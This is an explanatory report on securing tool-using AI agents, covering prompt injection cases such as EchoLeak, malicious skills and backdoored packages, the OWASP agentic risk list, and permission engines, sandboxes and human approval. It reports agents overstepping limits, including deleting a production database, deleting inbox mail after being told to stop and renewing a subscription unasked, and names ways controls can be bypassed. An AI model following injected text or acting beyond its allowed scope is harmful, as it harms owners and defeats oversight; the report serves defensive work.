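# Security guidance for AI agents that use tools: sorting actions, reviewing plugins and applying zero trust

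## Why do AI agents need security rules of their own?

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools, with limited human intervention. While a chatbot returns text for a person to act on, an agent can run the command, send the message or make the payment itself, often with its owner's credentials. Since late 2025, government agencies, AI laboratories and security practitioners have published guides for people who deploy agents. The guides cover which actions an agent may take alone, how to check a tool before installing it, and how to authorise each tool call.

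### The parts of an agent

An AI assistant might run on one person's private computer with access to a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a mailbox and a web browser. OpenClaw is a product of this kind. It can browse the web, read and write files and send email on its owner's behalf. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), it collected over 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week.

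The shell, the mailbox and the browser are tools, and a tool is any function that an agent can call. The language model only produces text. Software called a harness connects it to its instructions, its tools and the machine where the work happens. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find a hotel confirmation and write the dates into a calendar file. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a call to the mailbox search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again, and the loop continues until the file holds the dates. A harness does not itself isolate anything, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). Whether a bad command can reach the rest of the computer depends on the environment in which the harness runs it.

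Owners can extend an agent in two common ways. One is to install a skill, a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives the agent a new ability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis* explains that a skill's code in OpenClaw runs with the agent's own permissions. Anyone who installs a skill for the assistant therefore lets the skill's author use the shell. The other way is to connect the agent to a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for discovering and calling a server's tools. An MCP server might give the assistant access to a payment service or a company database.

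The mailbox and the browser bring in text that strangers wrote, and the harness puts this text into the same input as the owner's request. This allows prompt injection, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other government agencies co-wrote, gives the example of a phishing email that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

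Two principles limit an agent's access and autonomy. The older one, least privilege, gives an actor only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For the hotel errand, that means reading the mailbox and writing to one file, with no shell access. OWASP, an open-source security community, has added "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases as the minimum autonomy an agent needs for safe, bounded tasks. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes it as the narrowest capability that still completes the task. An agent can satisfy least privilege without satisfying least agency. For example, an assistant that answers mail needs permission to send, so least privilege allows it, but least agency also covers whether it should send without asking, or send a thousand messages an hour.

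Blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place. OpenAI distinguishes it from the reachable surface, which is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The assistant's reachable surface includes every file, every message and most of the web. Requiring the owner to approve each outgoing email shrinks the blast radius, though perhaps by less than the owner expects, because the assistant has still read the private messages and could leak their contents through the browser. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can stop a bad reply, but it cannot undo the reading of sensitive records or close other permitted channels.

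### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

Ordinary access control uses a password, key or token to identify the caller and a list of permissions to determine what that caller may do. Permissions always allow more than the job requires. A clerk with access to the payment system, for example, could pay for many things that nobody asked the clerk to buy.

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent would handle the same invoice workflow. All three can process an approved invoice, but they respond differently when a document-signing subscription that the workflow depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and passes the decision to someone else. The conventional software stops because its developers wrote no rule for renewals. The agent may infer that renewal would help the invoices go through, and attempt the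 payment.

Renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, when the organisation only asked the agent to handle invoices. The renewal could still pass every technical check, because the vendor may be approved and the amount may fall within the limit. Judgement holds back an employee and fixed rules hold back conventional software, but an agent can't be relied on to have either safeguard. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, while letting routine invoices through.

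AI agents need additions to existing security rules, mainly for cases where an agent is permitted to take an action but should not take it. The guides largely accept that the problem is not new, since employees overstep too and security teams have handled over-privileged software for decades. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents handled inside existing security frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. They add that controls designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) says more specifically that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has. It therefore builds on zero trust, an established approach that checks every request on its merits and assumes a breach may already have happened.

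### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

In the joint government guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use an imagined scenario to show how an outsider can exploit that point. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's outputs and accept its actions without checking them.

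A malicious actor then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had worried about because it could do little by itself. The attacker uses it to gain the agent's excessive privileges and, with carefully crafted requests, can alter contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. No alert goes off, and the audit log shows a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

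The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The attacker in the scenario needs no password for the payment system because the request comes from the procurement agent. The system confirms that the agent may approve payments, then pays without checking where the request began. A stronger password for the agent would not have helped, but narrower access, or a check on each request that considered its origin, could have stopped the attack.

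The agencies invented this scenario as an illustration, but the assistant with the mailbox is open to the same abuse. A stranger cannot read the owner's mail but can write to the owner. If the assistant treats the stranger's message as an instruction to forward old correspondence, the stranger is using the owner's access. EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot, had this effect. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how Copilot leaked data under the victim's own permissions, without a click from the victim. Copilot lacked a barrier between text that arrived from outside and actions that sent data out.

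### Three sources of harm

In EchoLeak, the harm starts with an outside attacker, who needs only a way to reach the agent's input, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The attacker installs nothing, and the agent's tools all work as intended.

A malicious tool is a different problem, because the owner has allowed it into the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "squatting", in which someone publishes a harmful tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. They also warn that agents choose tools partly by their written descriptions and pick those with persuasive descriptions more often, which a dishonest publisher can easily exploit. The ordinary software an agent relies on can also be compromised. In March 2026, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, stayed on the Python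 package index for three hours. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

The third source needs no adversary, because an agent can make a mistake or do more than its owner asked. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. This technically meets the goal but makes the system less safe. In a real case that Sotiropoulos recounts, a coding agent from the company Replit generated a maintenance task that nobody had requested and ran a command that deleted a production database.

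Some cases fit more than one of these categories. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies classify this under agent behaviour, but it is also an attack by a person, and the agent is again a confused deputy.

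The distinction still matters for choosing defences. A filter for hostile text doesn't help with the uptime agent, whose input contains none, and reviewing a skill before installation doesn't protect against a hostile email that arrives next month. A hard limit on what the assistant can delete or send helps against all three sources of bad actions.

OWASP lists these risks in more detail in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits the work to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Each entry below has the name and case that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) gave it at the launch in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

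| Entry | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal with an attacker's | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses permitted tools to harmful effect | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent holds or inherits more authority than it should | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component alters the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
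| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through linked agents | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None |
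| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", and they name a case for six of the ten. Their launch post only describes the other four, and it gives no figures for how often any of the ten occurs. More evidence has since become available. OWASP's separate report on the state of agentic security listed plausible threats in its 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition, according to Help Net Security, draws on catalogued vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports.

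### The main guides

The rest of this report refers repeatedly to the joint government guidance, the OWASP list, the guides from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a fifth document, the *openclaw-security-practice-guide* by the security firm SlowMist. SlowMist's guide divides risky commands into red lines, for which the agent must stop and get the owner's approval, and yellow lines, which it may run but must record. It is written for OpenClaw itself to read. The owner is meant to paste it into a chat with OpenClaw, which then assesses the rules and sets up most of the protections.

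| Guide | Date | Audience | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowMist, *openclaw-security-practice-guide* | Early 2026; versions 2.7 and 2.8 Beta | The OpenClaw agent and its owner | One user's Linux server, where the agent has full administrative (root) rights |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Design, development, deployment and operation of agents built on language models |
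| Anthropic, *Zero Trust for AI agents* | May 2026 | Security and risk leaders | Autonomous agents in enterprises |
| OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise* | August 2026 | Security leaders and technical decision-makers | Autonomous agents in enterprises, whether the firm or a provider runs them |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | The ten most critical risks of agentic applications |

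The six agencies come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two US agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. CISA (2026) announced the joint release on 1 May.

In September 2026, after publishing its agentic list, OWASP (2026) announced a new Agent Control Standard and a 2026 edition of its older Top 10 for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is still first in the new Top 10, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists excessive agency third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition.

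None of the five guides is binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners present their measures as recommendations and state in a disclaimer that the material is general and should not be taken as legal advice. The two AI companies are advising customers, and OWASP cannot compel anyone to follow its documents, even those it calls standards. Some of the technical groundwork is also unsettled. OpenAI cites a proposed scheme for authenticating agents, which it labels an individual draft, not an Internet Engineering Task Force standard. A regulator or customer could still make any of the guides' measures compulsory by writing them into a rule or contract.

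The guides are also written for very different deployments. The government agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped before automating it with an agent. SlowMist writes for an owner who has already given OpenClaw root rights, keeps installing new skills and wants as much capability as possible with the risk under control. It warns that its guide does not make OpenClaw "fully secure", and advises owners of weaker models not to apply all of it, because a model that misreads the rules could do more damage than one with no rules.

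## What enforces the rules: the model's judgement or a check outside it?

SlowMist's guide gives OpenClaw its red lines and yellow lines as text, and the model decides before each command whether the command crosses one. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put that decision in the harness, where ordinary code compares each proposed action with a list of rules. Both designs can include the same rule, such as never reading the owner's password file, but the difference between them matters when the model is wrong or someone has misled it.

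### Rules that the model applies to itself

SlowMist's *openclaw-security-practice-guide* calls its mechanism "behavioral self-inspection". If the owner asks the agent to free some disk space, for example, the model chooses a command and compares it with the guide's red lines. If the command matches one, the model stops for the owner's approval; otherwise the command runs. The guide also has the agent lock some files and run a nightly audit, but the audit only finds damage afterwards, so for most commands the model's own judgement is the only check before they run.

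SlowMist names four risks in this arrangement. The first is misjudgement, in which a weak model blocks harmless commands or lets dangerous ones through. The second is interpretation drift. A model that applies a rule too literally may block the best-known command for wiping a disk but miss another with the same effect, while one that applies it too broadly may forbid every download. The third is execution errors, which can occur because the agent also installs the protections. If it locks the wrong file, OpenClaw may stop working, and if that file is critical to the operating system, the owner may have to boot into recovery mode. The fourth is tampering with the guide. Because the guide is part of the agent's input, a malicious skill can use prompt injection to make the agent act as if the rules have changed.

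Better models should reduce the first three risks, which is partly why SlowMist recommends the newest reasoning models. It also expects them to detect more injection attempts. But the rules and the attack still both reach the model as text in its input, and the model has to tell them apart every time.

SlowMist also concedes that its red-line list cannot be complete, because Linux offers too many ways to do the same damage to list them all. It therefore advises treating any doubtful command as a red line. This is sensible, but it still depends on the model recognising that a command is doubtful.

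SlowMist describes this design as an experiment in implanting a "Mental Seal" in an AI. The team had tried building dedicated security skills, but a skill is only an external tool, and they preferred to change the agent's baseline judgement by giving it a manual. The design also requires little configuration by the owner, because the agent does most of the setup. SlowMist thinks conventional measures such as firewalls and locked files either get in an agent's way or do too little against prompt injection. Written principles can also cover cases that nobody anticipated. For example, an owner with a Mac can ask the model to adapt the Linux guide, and SlowMist says that an agent that has absorbed the guide will use it to assess other security tools.

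The last of these reasons is the most persuasive. A model can recognise that an unfamiliar command would wipe a disk, which a fixed list of commands cannot do. SlowMist's introduction to the guide gives no figure for how often OpenClaw recognises such commands. It offers drills in which owners simulate an attack and see whether the agent interrupts it, partly to find out whether the agent bypasses its own defences out of "obedience". Passing a drill shows that one model handled those attacks on that occasion, but not how it will handle a differently worded one.

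For owners of weak models, SlowMist's guide recommends only file locks, because a lock does not depend on the model's ability. But the guide assumes that OpenClaw runs with root rights, and a root user can remove the lock with a single command. An agent that an attacker has persuaded to ignore its red lines could presumably remove it too.

### Rules that code applies to each call

The other design relies on the fact that a model cannot run anything itself. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. To run the test suite, the model outputs a structured call that names a tool (here Bash, the shell) and gives its input (the command `npm test`). Claude Code checks the call against the developer's rules before running anything. A matching allow rule lets the command run, an ask rule makes Claude Code show the developer the command and wait for an answer, and a deny rule blocks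 the call.

When no rule matches, Claude Code follows the permission mode. In Manual mode, it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking and prompts the developer before running most other shell commands. A developer who refuses can attach a comment, which Claude Code passes to the model as the reason, and the model then continues.

This check does not use the model's reasoning as an input. A hostile web page might lead the model to act as if the owner wants a password file sent somewhere, but a rule that forbids reading the file would still block the read. Similarly, Anthropic's permissions documentation says that instructions in a prompt or in a project's standing instruction file shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

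A short settings file, adapted from a sample by Anthropic, shows what such rules look like:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run lint)", "Bash(npm run test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(curl *)", "Read(./.env)", "Read(./secrets/**)"]
  }
}
```

Each rule is a tool's name followed by a pattern for its input in parentheses. An asterisk in a Bash rule stands for any text. With this file, the agent can check and test the code without asking, but needs approval to push its work to a shared repository. The deny rules stop it from using the download program `curl` or opening the files where the project keeps its passwords and keys.

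Shell commands are harder to match against rules because one line can contain several commands. Claude Code splits such a line and checks each part, so a forbidden command can't run just because it shares a line with a permitted test command. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is permitted, and it is blocked if any part matches a deny rule.

### Which rule wins, and what happens by default

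When two rules match the same call, the products resolve the conflict differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific each rule is. In Anthropic's example, a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows one harmless command that lists files there. Claude Code still blocks the listing command, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. An administrator who wants the exception has to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones.

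Codex reaches a similar result with what OpenAI calls prefix rules, which match the opening words of a command. A rule for looking at proposed code changes on GitHub could be written like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

The inner list gives alternatives, so the rule covers both viewing and listing. The possible decisions are allow, prompt and forbidden, and if several match, the most restrictive one applies. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, a rule that states no decision counts as an allow rule. An allow rule lets Codex run the matching command without a prompt and outside its sandbox, the restricted environment that otherwise contains it, so a carelessly broad one removes both protections.

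OpenClaw keeps an allowlist of programs for each agent. An entry can name a program or its exact location, and can also restrict the arguments. An example in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* allows the Python interpreter to run one particular script. This restriction has no effect if the list also contains an entry for Python without argument limits, because that entry allows other scripts too.

OpenClaw uses the list differently depending on which of five modes the owner picks, according to its *Permission modes*. "Deny" blocks all commands on the host machine, and "allowlist" runs only listed ones. "Ask" sends anything unlisted to a person. "Auto" sends eligible cases to an automated reviewer first, and "full" runs commands without the ordinary prompts. The owner's configuration and a policy stored on the host machine both apply, and the stricter usually takes precedence, but some sessions with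 full permissions skip the host's approval check.

The order in which rules are evaluated differs between products. Docker's *Permissions* lists the order for its agent software as deny, allow, ask. Suppose a developer allows all `git` commands and adds an ask rule for pushes. Claude Code would prompt before a push, while software with Docker's order would allow it without asking, because the allow rule comes first. Anyone copying rules from one product to another should test commands that match more than one rule.

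| Product | Possible results | When rules conflict | A default to know about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allow, ask, deny | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | In Manual mode, read-only commands run and most other shell commands prompt |
| Codex | Allow, prompt, forbidden | The most restrictive result wins | A prefix rule with no stated decision allows the command |
| OpenClaw | Run, ask, review, block | The stricter policy wins, except in some full-permission sessions | Host commands run without prompts; on a sandbox host, OpenClaw blocks them |
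| Docker | Allow, ask, deny | Deny beats allow, and allow beats ask | The session's safety mode decides unmatched calls |

OpenClaw's defaults have also changed within a year. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an advisory in a public database of software flaws, lists "deny" as the default for the Mac host software in versions up to 2026.2.21. By May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed a no-approval mode as the default for host commands. In that mode, if a prompt did come up and nobody could answer it, OpenClaw fell back to full permission. In the current documentation, ordinary commands still run without approval by default, but a command that requires a prompt is refused by default if the prompt reaches no one.

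OpenClaw has an enforced rule engine, but its default host settings let ordinary commands through. An owner who pastes in SlowMist's guide and changes nothing else may therefore still depend on the model's interpretation of the red lines. According to the OpenClaw documentation, owners can use "allowlist" if they have a known set of safe commands, and "ask" if they want a person to review every new one.

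The rules in coding agents mostly cover shell commands and files, but researchers have proposed policy languages whose rules can cover any tool. In Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a rule can set conditions on a tool call's arguments and specify a fallback if the call doesn't meet them. For example, a policy for an agent that pays invoices might allow payments only to listed vendors and below a fixed amount. Progent can also have a language model draft the policy from the user's request, and ordinary code then enforces it.

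Such a policy would stop a payment to a stranger. Unless someone had written a rule about new commitments, it might not stop the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example, where the vendor and amount could be acceptable. Having a model write the rules saves labour, but SlowMist's misjudgement problem can then arise when the rules are written. If the model drafts a rule that is too permissive, the code will enforce it as written.

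### Checking the command that will actually run

An enforced rule is only useful if the engine checks the same action that the computer performs. Because of CVE-2026-26325, a flaw in OpenClaw, the software could evaluate one version of a command against the allowlist and then execute another. A forbidden command could therefore run even if the rules were well written and the evaluation was correct.

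The flaw in the OSV advisory had a similar effect. On Macs, an allowlist entry that gave only a program's name matched any program with that name, including a different file in the current folder, so OpenClaw could run a program the owner had not approved. According to the advisory, the flaw is of medium severity and affected only owners who had turned on the optional allowlist and used name-only entries. Under the current rules, a name alone matches only a program the system finds through its standard search path, and an owner can list a full location to trust one specific copy.

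Another gap is that a script can change during the several minutes a person may take to approve a command. OpenClaw therefore ties the approval to details of the command, which its *Policy as code* lists as the command in its canonical form, the working directory, a fingerprint of the environment settings and fingerprints of the files involved. If any of these changes after approval, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. When it sends an approved command to another machine, it forwards the stored version and discards later edits.

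OpenClaw calls the file check best-effort, because programming languages can load code in more ways than the check can track. When OpenClaw needs to identify a script and can't narrow it to exactly one file, it refuses the request. This will block some legitimate work, but a person's approval would mean little if the code that ran could differ from what they were shown.

When a file is a link to another file, Claude Code also checks its permission rules against both. An allow rule applies only if both the link and the file behind it match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. A link inside an approved folder therefore can't expose a forbidden file elsewhere. When the tool opens the file, Claude Code checks that the path still leads where it did during the permission check. Claude Code asks for approval if it can't fully parse a shell command, and always asks if the command is longer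 than 10,000 characters.

All of this makes the engine's text matching accurate, but the engine still doesn't interpret what the text means. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can be started in other ways. The sample file above blocks an ordinary `curl` command, but not every other way to download a file.

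SlowMist's concern about overly literal reading applies fully to text patterns, which, unlike a model, have no chance of detecting that an odd command does the same thing as a forbidden one. Allowlists handle this better than deny lists, because an unfamiliar command doesn't match and the engine asks for approval or refuses. But allowlists are weak when they include programs whose job is to run other programs. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows a development tool to be followed by any command, including one that deletes the whole project. It advises writing a separate rule for each inner command. OpenClaw has an optional check for code passed directly to an interpreter on the command line, but it is off by default.

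### Sandboxes and limits on where data can go

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a running process can reach, instead of interpreting the command. For example, a rule can deny access to `.env`, a file in which projects often keep passwords. Claude Code applies this rule to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognises as reading files, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. If the sandbox is on and blocks the same path, the script still starts, but the operating system returns an error when the script tries to open the file. The same restriction applies to any program the script launches.

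OpenClaw documents the same division of labour. Its tool policy filters tools by name and does not check their side effects, so if an owner forbids the file-writing tool but permits the shell, the agent can still write files through the shell. The sandbox is meant to restrict those side effects.

Network access needs its own limit. Egress control restricts where a system can send data, even after the agent has read something sensitive. Codex can route outgoing traffic through a network policy that starts from an allowlist of domains. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an exact host name matches only itself, while other patterns cover subdomains. A single asterisk allows any public host that no rule denies, and OpenAI says to treat it as broad access. An administrator's network requirements do not turn the network on if the active sandbox keeps it off.

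OpenAI's enterprise guide explains why this has to go together with the other limits. A policy that permits an agent to analyse customer records is incomplete if nothing limits where the records can be sent, and a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can limit the web-fetching tool to a few domains, but if the shell is open, the agent can still reach any address with an ordinary download program.

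Datawhale's *The Security Sandbox*, a community tutorial on OpenClaw, argues for several independent layers because file restrictions do not stop a command from running, command rules do not stop data from leaving, and network limits do not prevent accidental deletion on the local disk. The tutorial also has the agent run under an ordinary user account with few privileges, so that it cannot change system files even if the other three layers fail. The owners SlowMist writes for have given OpenClaw root rights, so they lack this last barrier.

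Turning on one layer of protection can weaken another. When a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if a rule requires one before every shell command. Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that general prompt, though narrower ask rules, such as one for pushes, still apply. This is reasonable when the sandbox restricts access tightly, but if the developer has opened it to many folders and domains, it provides little protection in place of the prompt.

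Rules for one layer can also change what another layer allows. In Claude Code, allowing web fetches from a named domain adds that domain to the sandbox's network allowlist, so shell commands can reach it too. The seemingly broader rule, which allows the fetching tool without naming domains, doesn't change the allowlist.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If an agent calls a payment service through an MCP server, the payment happens on someone else's computer, so file limits on the developer's laptop don't affect it. Even with egress control, a permitted destination can still receive the wrong data. For example, an agent allowed to send email can email a customer list. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, such as a threshold in the payment system or protections in the code repository. The permissions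 attached to the agent's credentials also affect what it can do.

### Who can change the rules?

Moving the rules into code does not remove SlowMist's fourth weakness, tampering. The rules are then stored in a settings file or a database, and anyone who can edit it can tamper with them.

Claude Code treats rules that grant access differently from rules that restrict it. A project downloaded from a stranger may come with its own settings file. Claude Code applies the file's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict access, but in an interactive session it doesn't apply the allow rules until the developer has seen them listed and accepted the folder as trusted. A deny rule at any level of the settings overrides allow rules at every other level. Companies can also deploy managed settings, and Anthropic gives an example that uses them to ignore all permission rules from user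 and project files.

According to Anthropic, deny rules still apply in the mode that skips permission prompts. But that mode lets the agent write to protected folders, including the one that holds Claude Code's project settings, and Anthropic intends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't do damage.

Anthropic documents a gap in the deny-first principle. Users can install add-ons called mods, which can answer permission checks. On a machine with managed settings or a company login, a mod by default can't approve a call that a deny rule blocks. A mod can approve such a call for individuals who have neither, and they are the users most likely to install add-ons casually.

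OpenClaw lets agents request lasting changes to its configuration through a special tool. In a run with full access, which is the default, OpenClaw authorises permitted changes without an approval prompt, while restricted runs need a person's approval. Other restrictions still limit what an agent can change. But the default is permissive for an agent that reads strangers' emails, and OpenClaw recommends denying a set of tools to any agent that handles untrusted content.

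### Attempted actions and completed effects

OpenAI uses an imagined case to show how these controls fit together. A developer wants a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a program that reads structured text. The agent may read the private repository that holds the code, run tests the organisation has approved and submit a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production. However, the repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.

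If the agent follows that text, an instruction to ignore suspicious content has failed, and an agent with no other protection is exposed. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". In OpenAI's setup, package and repository policies block the unsafe changes. The agent can propose a fix but not merge it, so a harmful proposal would still need someone else's approval. Egress controls help contain the attempt, and activity records let the security team investigate it.

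The agent has still done something wrong. It has wasted time and may have written a harmful change into the draft, but it has not affected production. OpenAI says the purpose of the exercise is to separate an attempted action from a completed impact. Better judgement in the model should reduce the number of attempts, while enforced controls determine how many succeed.

The same distinction affects how a team should test its agents and read its logs. If the agent refuses a planted instruction, the team has evidence about the model, but it hasn't tested the repository's protections, because no change reached them. To test those, the team has to assume the model will comply and check that the change still fails. After an incident, OpenAI wants records of the attempt, the policy decision and the effect, so that responders can tell a blocked action from one that went through. OpenAI also bases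 an incident's severity partly on what changed.

In OpenAI's scheme, a reviewing model can still flag ambiguous cases and recommend human review, which a spending threshold cannot do. OpenAI calls such checks advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. SlowMist's red lines are advisory in this sense whenever the model alone applies them, even though the guide words them as prohibitions.

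## When should a person approve an action, and does approval work?

An ask rule makes the harness wait for a person, so it protects the owner only if that person notices a problem. The guides rely on approval for the most dangerous actions. Studies from 2026 suggest that people who answer many prompts miss most of the harmful ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that answers approval prompts in the user's place.

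### Which actions should wait for a person

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case that shows why. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. An enforced rule to ask first would have held each deletion until she answered.

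Under the agencies' guidance, an agent must not carry out a high-impact action until a person approves it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer. Requests to delete logs or audit records go into quarantine until a person reviews and approves them. In the agencies' patching scenario, this rule would have held back the insider's request to clean up the firewall logs but let the patch go ahead.

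The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a human approve high-stakes ones. They don't specify how many agents must agree or whether the agents can share a model. This is a significant gap, because copies of one model that read the same misleading text could easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI says agents should need explicit approval to change production systems, move sensitive data, or take significant financial or external actions. If a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, the agent should pause and ask for a decision. OpenAI prefers permissions that expire to lasting increases in authority, and advises re-evaluating the task after each approved step. So if a manager lets the invoice agent renew one subscription, the agent would not have permission to renew others.

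### What an approval should show

A person can only judge an action if the approval prompt describes it. OpenAI says reviewers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For example, an assistant's owner could see a reason to refuse "Send the customer list to this address outside the company", but would learn almost nothing about the action from "Allow the mail tool?"

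Many prompts fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, which the study attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have had to answer per session.

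The scope of an approval matters too. Codex and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners. A session-wide approval is convenient, but it covers actions that nobody has seen yet. The practitioners also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

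Refusing a command may not prevent its effect either, because agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. The next prompt may show a different command with the same effect, and a user who sees only commands could refuse the first and approve the second. The study recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

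Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but a developer can also reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to fix a bug, so the gap does not reliably show how carefully users check for danger.

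Anthropic also measured this more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

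Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated reviewer. The testers also had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and the dangerous command never ran. Someone guarding their own production database might check more carefully. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

People did much better in Yan's study, which involved 113 participants without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked roughly 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

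The two studies tested people in different situations, which probably explains much of the gap. Yan's participants had supervision as their main task and saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and faced one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to daily work with an agent. Yan's result still shows that people can catch bad actions when prompts are few and problems are common.

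Yan's third group set standing rules and blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions at the moment of action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, people had approved 133 by hand. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably reduce the total time spent once Yan included setup.

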